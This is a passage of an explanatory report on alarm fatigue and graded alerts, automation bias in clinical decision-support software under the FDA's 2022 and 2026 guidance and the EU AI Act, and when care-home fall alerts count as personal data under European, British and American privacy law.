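An alert with a 27% chance of being true is well worth answering if missing someone is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, because the cut-off is then 5%. It isn't worth answering if the two mistakes are equally bad, which puts the cut-off at 50%. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. It also treats each visit separately, but a carer who makes many needless visits has less time for everyone else and may stop answering alerts promptly.

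### When people stop answering

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. In the first of four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. When it raised an alarm, they had to decide whether to send a container for reworking, with no other information about its quality. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. In a practice session, students learned how reliable the system was, and the experimenters then told them the exact figures.

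By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and almost all when 70% or 90% were true. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost every alarm.

Students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, so they did best by ignoring any alarm that was less than 50% likely to be true. Ignoring alarms also left them more time for the orders. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a care home, where staff who ignored all 67 alerts would be right in 49 cases but would leave 18 residents without help.

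In the second experiment, students could check an alarm against other data before responding, and the cry-wolf effect shrank greatly. It also shrank greatly when checking took more effort, but having another task affected the result. A night carer can check an alert by visiting the room, but may be helping someone else when the alert arrives.

Conditions are similar in health care, where between 1% and 20% of alarms gave useful information in published measurements. About 12% of alerts from the commercial sepsis model discussed earlier were correct.

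In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed nurses responding to monitor alarms for 100 children. Fewer than 1% of the alarms called for action. The median response time was about ten minutes overall, 5.5 minutes for children whose earlier alarms had required intervention, and 10.7 minutes for other children. Nurses answered alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in a median of 1.2 minutes. The nurses seem to have used what they knew about the child and the type of alarm to decide which alarms could wait. The study was observational, so it can't show how much of the delay came from false alarms and how much from other work.

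More false alarms do not always make performance worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft that might come too close. Twelve pilots used an alert that produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve used a more sensitive one that produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group was better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic and kept the cursor closer to the target, though it responded about a second more slowly in some conditions.

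About 70% of the more sensitive alerts were still true, which may explain why pilots kept using them. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit for systems in which most alerts are false.

People who pay attention to an alarm may judge it less critically than they should. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it. A false alarm can therefore lead people to act when they shouldn't (a commission error). Frequent false alarms can also lead others to ignore a real emergency.

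### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than one level, which may show how urgent an event is or how likely it is to be real. For example, a system could give a yellow warning for a probability between 5% and 50% and a red alarm above that. This separates doubtful alerts from probable ones without silencing the doubtful ones, but the extra detail also reveals more about the resident being monitored to anyone who sees the screen.

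In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced alarms graded by likelihood. Their participants steered a cursor while judging whether four numbers on a screen indicated an event. A simulated monitor used colours or synthetic speech to report how likely the event was. The researchers concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. But the experiment had only four participants, and Wickens and Colcombe report that the graded alarm improved event detection only when steering was difficult.

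Wickens and Colcombe's experiments found no overall benefit from a three-level alert. With the less sensitive system, pilots steered worse with three levels than with two. In four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation, graded alerts again failed to offset the drawbacks of a more sensitive alarm. But in Wickens and Colcombe's design, the middle level marked aircraft due to pass at a distance close to the three-mile limit, so pilots may have read it as a measure of distance rather than of how likely the alert was to be true.

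Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), tested alarm levels based directly on likelihood. Sixty people worked in the simulated chemical plant, where 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. Both alarm systems produced 68 alerts per 100 containers. With the ordinary alarm, every alert was red and 43% were true. The graded system produced 16 red alarms, 88% of them true, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of them true.

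When people couldn't check the alerts, they answered about 70% of the ordinary ones. With the graded system, they answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They also made fewer wrong decisions overall and completed more orders than with the ordinary alerts.

The improvement came mostly from avoiding needless repairs. People could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level, so we can estimate how many of each they answered. With the ordinary alarm, they would have repaired about 20 faulty containers and 27 good ones. With the graded alarm, they would have repaired about 18 faulty ones and 13 good ones. The grading probably did not help people catch more faults, because about half the faults came with yellow warnings, which people mostly ignored.

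When people could check the contents of a container, both groups made few mistakes. The group with ordinary alarms checked the container after 92% of alarms. The group with graded alarms checked after the same share of yellow warnings but only 37% of red ones, which left more time for the orders. Checking took one click and gave a definite answer, so the result may overstate the benefit of graded alarms for staff who have to walk to another room to check.

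*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared an ordinary alarm with systems that had two or three levels of alert. The 44 student participants could not check the alerts. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the share of true alerts at each level.

| System | Alerts answered | Faulty containers repaired | Needless repairs |
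|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 17 | 11 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

The students made significantly fewer needless repairs with either graded system. The number of faults they missed did not differ significantly between the three systems. With the most detailed system, they treated yellow almost like green, although about six of the 34 yellow warnings were true.

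This raised the possibility that people were reducing three levels of alert to two responses, act or ignore. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding an ordinary alarm with a stricter cut-off. It sounded only for cases that the most detailed system would have marked amber or red, so about 69% of its alarms were true. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but increases missed events, as OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* explains. Participants still missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, because they answered nearly every alert. Compared with the sensitive ordinary alarm, the system with three levels of alert also improved their ability to tell faulty containers from good ones, but the two-level system brought no significant improvement.

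The result depends partly on the points system. Students lost as many points for missing a fault as for making a needless repair, which gave them a reason to ignore doubtful alerts. Staff who knew that a missed emergency could be fatal might respond to more of these alerts. The researchers also note that few designers would want to be responsible for an alarm designed to miss some events. They see more room for stricter cut-offs in medicine, where problems often develop gradually and a stricter alarm may still sound, but later.

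A care home could use the same reasoning to compare two sensor settings. Suppose a stricter cut-off lowers sensitivity from 90% to 75% but raises specificity from 95% to 99%. In 1,000 checks, staff would receive about 25 alerts instead of 67, and 15 of them would be true instead of 18. If staff answered every alert, the more sensitive setting would help three more residents. But if they answered all the alerts from the stricter setting and only 70% of those from the sensitive one, the stricter setting would help 15 residents and the sensitive one about 13. If staff answered every alert from the stricter setting, the sensitive one would help more residents only if they answered more than about 83% of its alerts.

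## What regulators say about lists, single recommendations and risk scores

In the United States, companies can sell some decision aids for doctors without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and how an aid displays its advice can affect whether it qualifies. From 2022, software could qualify if it listed several treatments, but not if it named only the best one. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias but has no rule about how many options to show.

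### The American exemption

US law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which may need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision aids by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. An aid is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
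2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The first criterion rules out many aids regardless of their format. Software that analyses mammograms is a device whether it shows one rating or a ranked list. The third criterion covers only advice to health professionals, so software that advises patients or family carers is also a device. The choice between a list and a single recommendation therefore matters mainly for software that works from medical records and advises professionals.

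The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in guidance, which is not legally binding but shows developers what to expect. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of the version issued in September 2022. The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new one on 29 January without a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The current text is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

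### The two versions compared

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List or prioritised list of options | Meets criterion 3 | Meets criterion 3 |
| Single specific output | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | Some longer-term scores are among the examples of software the FDA will leave alone |
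| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3, with a warning about single outputs | Discussed under criterion 4, without that warning |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |

The FDA describes its new policy on software that gives a single recommendation as enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could withdraw the policy later. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, wrongly describes the change as allowing this software to count as "non-device".

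The FDA moved one function closer to full exemption. In 2022, it classed software as a device if it identified a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. The 2026 guidance gives the example of software that tells a doctor that a patient belongs to the group for whom a particular drug is approved. This software is exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion. Both programs could show a doctor the same drug name, but the second reports that the patient matches the drug's official labelling instead of choosing a treatment.

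In its examples, the FDA's treatment of risk scores depends on the data used and how soon someone must act. The agency will not enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, or software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It still oversees software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours and software that adds genetic data without established relevance.

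Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't say where the boundary lies between 24 hours and the longer term. In the transcript of the FDA's March briefing for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that the 24-hour example doesn't qualify because the doctor would not have time to consider the basis for the prediction. He added that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still qualify. Qualification therefore depends on how much time the doctor has, which the prediction period indicates only roughly.

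The same official said the policy covers a single risk score where providing one is "clinically appropriate". The guidance sets a slightly different test, which is whether only one option is clinically appropriate. That test makes sense for a choice of drugs but is hard to apply to a risk score, because a score isn't one of several options.

### The four-diagnosis example under both versions

Suppose the program in the four-diagnosis example works from medical records, is not meant for urgent decisions and explains its reasoning adequately. The unordered set (B or A) and the ranked list meet the third criterion under both versions. The single recommendation of A failed that criterion under the 2022 version and would probably still be subject to the device rules under the new one. In one of its new examples, the FDA allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but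 B has a probability of 41%.

A list with probabilities is harder to classify. In 2022, the FDA treated a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease" as a specific output, which failed the third criterion. Read literally, this meant that a ranked list could qualify only without percentages, which gave developers a reason to omit figures showing that two diagnoses were nearly tied. The FDA has since deleted that sentence from its guidance, but none of the guidance's examples is a list of diagnoses with percentages.

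In the example about improbable alternatives, a program shows several diagnoses for some patients and only one for others, much as a prediction set does. The FDA does not say how improbable the alternatives must be. If the program omits alternatives based on its own probabilities, an overconfident model will show a single diagnosis too often. Calibration therefore matters more under this exception, although the guidance doesn't mention it.

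### Lists must also explain themselves

A list does not automatically qualify for the exemption. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed it and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data.

Two of the FDA's examples are programs that rank treatments. The first ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It is exempt because it gives the doctor the basis for the ranking, the full study reports and a summary of each study's strength, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second ranks depression treatments in a similar way, but it is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

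These recommendations address one weakness of ranked lists, that users often can't tell what the order is based on. But the criterion concerns what developers intend the software to let doctors do, and doctors may not do it. In the Berlin life-support experiment, most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but the official at the March briefing said the agency had no specific recommendations on what such tests should involve.

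In 2026, the FDA added advice to put the details most relevant to the decision first, to avoid information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger read this and other changes as a sign that the agency now expects less detailed disclosure. Shorter explanations may be easier for doctors to use, but they also leave out more of what doctors need to find errors.

### Automation bias is still in the guidance

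Some commentaries give the impression that the FDA is no longer concerned about automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA's revision removes a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and concludes that this lets more uses escape device regulation. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*, from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA revised its definition of automation bias.

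The FDA defines automation bias the same way in both versions, as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". In both, it also explains that this bias can lead to errors of commission and omission. The FDA moved this discussion from the third criterion to the fourth, as Gonzalez and Newberger and Cooley correctly report. It removed the statement that a single output may make automation bias more likely than a list would, and a later warning that doctors may accept a single output even when it is wrong.

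The FDA still considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it judges whether a doctor can review a recommendation independently. Software that analyses a patient's records and raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. The sepsis treatment model described earlier would probably be one too, whichever of its three displays it used, because doctors in intensive care may have little time to examine the basis for its recommendations. Staff using the care-home system couldn't review the basis for an alert either, because a resident may be lying on the floor.

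Urgency does not depend only on where the software is used. At the March briefing, the official said that being used in acute care does not by itself make a decision aid a device, and that some alerts can be exempt. One example is a warning that two prescribed drugs interact, which the doctor can usually look up before deciding what to do.

### The evidence the FDA cites

Both versions cite one source on automation bias, M. L. Cummings's 2004 paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, from an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference. In 2022, the FDA cited it for the claim that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. In 2026, the FDA cited it for the claim that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

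The paper's subject fits the second claim better. In 2022 the FDA used this paper, which is about time-critical systems, to support a general distinction between single outputs and lists in medicine, and cited no clinical experiment that compared them. That is a larger problem than the paper's age. Cooley criticises the FDA for still relying on a single article from 2004, but age alone is a weak objection, because some of the best experiments on automation bias are older.

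Later experiments do not clearly support the FDA's distinction between lists and single recommendations. In the sepsis experiment, physicians shown several options did no better than those shown one recommendation, and in the Japanese trial, a list of ten diagnoses influenced doctors even when all ten were wrong. The FDA had some reason to be cautious, because in an older military simulation, single recommendations did the most harm when the advice was wrong. But the evidence was too weak to justify treating lists as safer in general.

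The claim about urgency is plausible but too definite, given the mixed evidence on time pressure described earlier. The FDA's simpler reason for regulating urgent uses is that a doctor without enough time can't review the basis for the advice.

### Critics of the old and new rules

*FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, an October 2022 analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote into the 2016 law. The law's third criterion requires only that software support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It doesn't mention single options, risk scores or urgency. The firm saw good arguments for challenging the guidance in court. In 2023, an industry group petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance, according to RAPS. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy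 objected in 2024 that the guidance departed from the law.

King & Spalding also pointed out that, as a result, software could use a woman's family history, earlier mammograms and BRCA1 gene status to suggest more frequent screening, but could not state her risk of breast cancer. The doctor would see a recommendation based on high risk but not the figure needed to judge it.

The law firm Frier Levitt explains another complaint, that the rule forced developers to offer artificial choices when clinical guidelines supported a single treatment. This is a good objection when the extra options are clearly worse, since they only give an unsure doctor more ways to choose badly, but it is weaker when several treatments are reasonable, because a doctor shown only one doesn't see the others.

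The new rule depends on telling these situations apart, and the FDA has given developers little help with this. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". An article in the National Law Review adds that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Doctors could often reasonably choose between several antibiotics for such a patient, so a developer might take the example as permission to recommend one drug even when others would also be appropriate.

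Gonzalez and Newberger criticise the FDA for making substantial changes without asking for public comment. They think its earlier oversight of low-risk software was sometimes too strict, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry most about software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses without proper validation.

The FDA treats longer-term risk scores more leniently because a doctor has time to question them. But if a hospital's one-year risk estimates are consistently too low, it may need a year or more of results to notice. The FDA still recommends that developers describe their validation studies, but software covered by the new policy can reach hospitals without the FDA first checking those studies.

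### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main design duties on two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage and recruitment. The second is AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law. As adopted, the Act included many medical devices in the second group.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must supply the system to the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital) in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and stresses it for systems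 that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

The same paragraph requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. All these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

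Making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal. In Skitka's experiments, on-screen reminders did not help, and training reduced only commission errors. A warning in the manual may therefore do little to change how people use the system, and Article 14 does not specify whether one would be enough. Providers also have limited control over working conditions. If a hospital gives its doctors two minutes per case, they may know about automation bias but have no time to check the advice.

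Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives providers little guidance on how to display advice. It states no preference between a list and a single recommendation, and it doesn't require a ranking, a probability or a particular colour scheme. An uncalibrated percentage could conflict with the duty to help people interpret the output correctly, but the article doesn't mention calibration. Unlike the FDA's 2022 guidance, it gives providers no incentive to add options just to qualify for an exemption.

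The article is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. The rule does not cover checks that only confirm whether a traveller is the person in the passport, which was the task in the face-matching experiments.

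These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The delay was partly due to late supporting technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission formally publishes the reference of such a standard, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to it meets the legal requirements it covers. More detailed rules on how to display advice are therefore more likely to come from standards than from the Act.

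## When an alert about a patient or resident counts as anonymous

A care alert has to lead staff to the person who may need help, so it can't be anonymous to them. It may still hide that person's identity from others who see it, such as the system's supplier, a visitor passing the screen, or an analyst reading the logs later. Under European law, the same alert can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

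Staff may use an alert that isn't anonymous, but data protection law then applies to it. The care home must have a legal basis for using the data, keep it secure and tell residents what happens to it.

### Three alerts in a home with 40 rooms

Suppose a home has 40 single rooms, 12 of them in the east wing, and a sensor detects a fall in Room 12, which is in that wing. The resident is one of two women over 90 who live there. The last column assumes that staff visit the possible rooms in random order until they find her.

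| Alert | Residents it could mean | Rooms visited on average |
|---|---|---|
| Room 12, fall | 1 | 1 |
| East wing, woman over 90, fall | 2 | 1.5 |
| East wing, fall | 12 | 6.5 |

The alert about the whole wing protects the resident's privacy best but doesn't identify her room. At 30 seconds a room, staff would need more than three minutes on average to reach her, and six if hers were the last room they tried. With the alert about a woman over 90, carers could reach her nearly as quickly as with the room number, but only if they already knew which residents fit the description. An agency nurse on a first shift would have to look up who they were.

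The number of candidates also overstates the protection when the reader knows more than the alert contains. If one resident accounts for half of all falls in the east wing, a reader who knows this can guess that resident from "East wing, fall" and be right half the time, the same as if there were only two equally likely candidates.

### The European definitions

Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The test for identifiability in Recital 26, as quoted in Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*, covers all the means that the controller or another person is "reasonably likely" to use, considering factors such as cost, time and available technology. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use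 the data, here the home. If nobody can be identified by such means, the data is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

According to ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* (2025), Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. Replacing a name with a room number barely meets this definition, since anyone in the corridor can identify the resident if names are on the doors.

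The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, is revising its advice on anonymity. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) divide the test into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. A fall alert relates to the resident who fell, so it is anonymous only if that resident is neither identified nor identifiable.

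The EDPB uses "identify" to mean distinguishing people from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of its examples, a live camera shows a street where several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. That combination identifies the person even if the viewer doesn't know who it is. The alert "Room 12, fall" singles out a resident in the same way.

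The chance of identification doesn't have to be zero for data to be anonymous, but it must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB also advises against relying on recipients having no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

### Personal data for one recipient but not another

Until recently, the EDPB took a stricter view of pseudonymised data. Its *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025), which summarises draft guidelines from January 2025, states that such data is still personal even when another party keeps the information needed to reverse it. Read literally, this would make a log of coded alerts personal data for everyone who held it, as long as the home kept the key. Lewis Silkin's *Pseudonymisation the EDPB guidelines and the CJEU Advocate General's opinion* (2025) describes the full guidelines as more qualified, with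 the data remaining personal if it and the key could be combined.

The EU Court of Justice rejected the broad version in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, decided that Deloitte had received personal data.

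According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the codes may effectively prevent others from identifying anyone. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that this applies to Deloitte, which received the coded comments, only if it can neither reverse the codes itself nor work out who wrote a comment by cross-checking it against other information.

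The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that those rules define personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words as the GDPR. The judgment therefore also guides how care homes and their suppliers should read the GDPR.

The Court held that the SRB still had a duty to inform people. That duty depends on whether the data is personal for the controller when the controller collects it, regardless of whether it is later personal for the recipient. By the same reasoning, a home that plans to send coded alerts to a university must tell residents so, even if the university could never identify them.

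The EDPB was still working on its pseudonymisation guidelines in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). So its 2025 statements about who holds the key are a poor guide on this point, and the judgment takes precedence over them.

### Staff and the supplier

None of the three alerts is anonymous to the staff on duty. The EDPB considers data clearly personal when someone is using it to evaluate, treat or influence a specific individual, which is the purpose of a care alert. Even "East wing, fall" is personal data for the home, because staff responding to it are certain to go from room to room to find out who fell.

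Suppose the supplier's server receives only "K7, fall", and only the home knows that K7 is Room 12. Under the EDPB's draft, whether data is personal for a processor (a company that handles data on a controller's behalf) is judged from the controller's perspective. The home can identify K7, so the alert is personal data for the supplier too, although *EDPS v SRB* might seem to make it anonymous. The supplier therefore has a processor's legal duties, including security and reporting breaches to the home.

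Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) describes this reasoning as hard to follow, because the GDPR could apply fully to a dataset held by a processor but not to the same dataset held by an independent recipient. The EDPB answers that controllers could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing. This is persuasive for care alerts, because a home that buys its alert system from a supplier depends on that supplier to keep residents' data safe, though it is less persuasive as an account of what the supplier can find out.

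The rule also affects a common clause in software contracts that lets suppliers use "anonymised" customer data to improve their own products. Mondaq argues that suppliers can't rely on this clause while the customer can still identify people in the data. A supplier that used old alerts to train a new fall detector would be acting for its own purposes, so whether the alerts count as anonymous would arguably depend on whether the supplier itself could identify residents. It might well be able to, since its engineers may hold the installation plan that links sensors to rooms, or hear residents' names during support calls.

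A contractual promise not to identify anyone would help only a little, because the EDPB doesn't count it as a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. The EDPB also warns controllers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, so a home should be wary of repeating a supplier's claim that its alerts are anonymous because they contain no names.

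### People who see the screen

A daughter visiting her mother sees "Room 12, fall" on a corridor screen and knows who lives there. The EDPB includes friends, partners and neighbours among the people who may be able to identify someone. They often have the background knowledge to do so but no access to the data, and a corridor screen gives them that access.

A delivery driver who knows none of the residents is a harder case. The driver wouldn't know the resident's name, but the alert still picks out one person, and the driver could look through the door of Room 12. Under the EDPB's definition, that is probably enough to make the alert personal data. The driver would learn almost nothing from "East wing, fall", but a resident who had just heard a crash next door would still know who had fallen.

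The home remains responsible for the screen in all these cases, because the alert is personal data when the home holds it. The home can't avoid that responsibility by arguing that most passers-by wouldn't have recognised the resident.

### People who read the logs

Someone who studies old alerts to see how quickly staff respond doesn't need to know who fell. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a company's quality-control team uses only pseudonymised data to check the medical advice its app gives. If a user has received bad advice, the team passes the user's code and a message to colleagues who can look up the user. A home could organise its analysis the same way, with a nurse manager looking up any resident whose code appears unusually often. The log would remain personal data, since the analyst and the nurse manager both work for the home, but fewer staff would see residents' names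 beside their falls.

An independent researcher may be in a different legal position. In another of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute, rather than the hospital, can identify the patients.

The draft offers three criteria for testing such data. No record should contain a combination of details unique to one person, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. Data that meets all three is anonymous, but if it fails one it needs further analysis, because a unique record can't always be traced to a person.

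A coded log of alerts would have trouble with the first two. The EDPB counts everything known to relate to the same person as one record, so all of K7's alerts form a single record. One fall at 2.14 a.m. reveals little, but a year of alerts will almost certainly form a pattern that no other resident shares. If K7's alerts stop on 14 March and a local newspaper prints a resident's death notice that week, a reader can link the whole year of alerts to a named person.

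Removing the codes and publishing only totals reduces the risk of identifying someone but doesn't always eliminate it. Suppose the east wing has 11 women and one man. One report lists seven falls in the wing in March, and another lists five among the women, so the man fell twice. According to the EDPB, a dataset counts as anonymous as a whole only if the protection works for everyone in it. Here it fails for the man, even though it is still hard to tell which women fell.

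Whether an alert is anonymous also depends on the researcher's own connections to the home. In the EDPB's example of a research institute with a table of diagnoses, relatives who knew a patient was included could recognise them from sex, year of birth and part of a postcode. The institute concludes that such people are extremely unlikely to obtain the table, because it is unpublished and well protected. That reasoning would not hold for a researcher who used to work at the home or whose grandfather lives there, because they would already have access to the data.

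### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed making the definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. The proposal is part of its Digital Omnibus but separate from the one that postponed duties under the AI Act. Under the text quoted in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

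The last part of the Commission's wording is the most contentious, and in February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS objected that it went further than the Court had. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, an organisation that can't identify anyone may still hold personal data if it is likely to pass the data to someone who can. An independent alarm company that knows residents only by code, but forwards every alert to the home, would therefore hold personal data under the draft, but might not under the Commission's wording. An article in National Law Review describes the two bodies' reading of the judgment as too broad.

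On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. It would keep the present definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. This would treat the home and its ordinary supplier the same way as the EDPB's draft does.

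The privacy group noyb, by contrast, argues that under the Council's text, pseudonyms such as user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR and companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). Both accounts could be right, because a new article can narrow how a definition works without changing its words. The Council's text is not yet law. Parliament had still to adopt its own position in October, and negotiations will begin only once it has, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

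### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR's basic definitions after leaving the EU. In its March 2025 guidance on anonymisation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can search the internet, read public records and ask questions, but has no specialist skills and doesn't break the law.

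For the 40-room home, such an intruder might find a family's public post about a 95th birthday party and match it to the alert "East wing, woman over 90, fall". But the intruder starts without inside knowledge, so the home has to consider neighbours and relatives separately.

The ICO's draft guidance on research, open for comment until 19 October 2026, stresses the need to consider whether people could be identified once their data is "in new hands", according to Mondaq's *ICO Launches Consultation On Draft Guidance Regarding Anonymisation And Pseudonymisation* (2026). It suggests limiting who receives the data or letting researchers analyse it inside a controlled system.

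### The American test

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) offers two ways to de-identify health data (45 CFR 164.514). Under the safe harbor method, a provider removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and most locations smaller than a state. The provider must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the person. Under expert determination, a qualified expert must find and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small.

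All three alerts from the 40-room home would fail the safe harbor method, because each gives a location inside one building and a live alert also reveals the date. Even the alert that leaves twelve candidates would fail, because the method depends on the kinds of detail in the data, not on how many people fit them. Age is less of a problem, since providers may group everyone aged 90 or over into a single category. A research log containing only "2026, woman, 90 or older, fall" could qualify. Expert determination is closer to the European approach, because the expert considers who will receive the data and what else they could find out.

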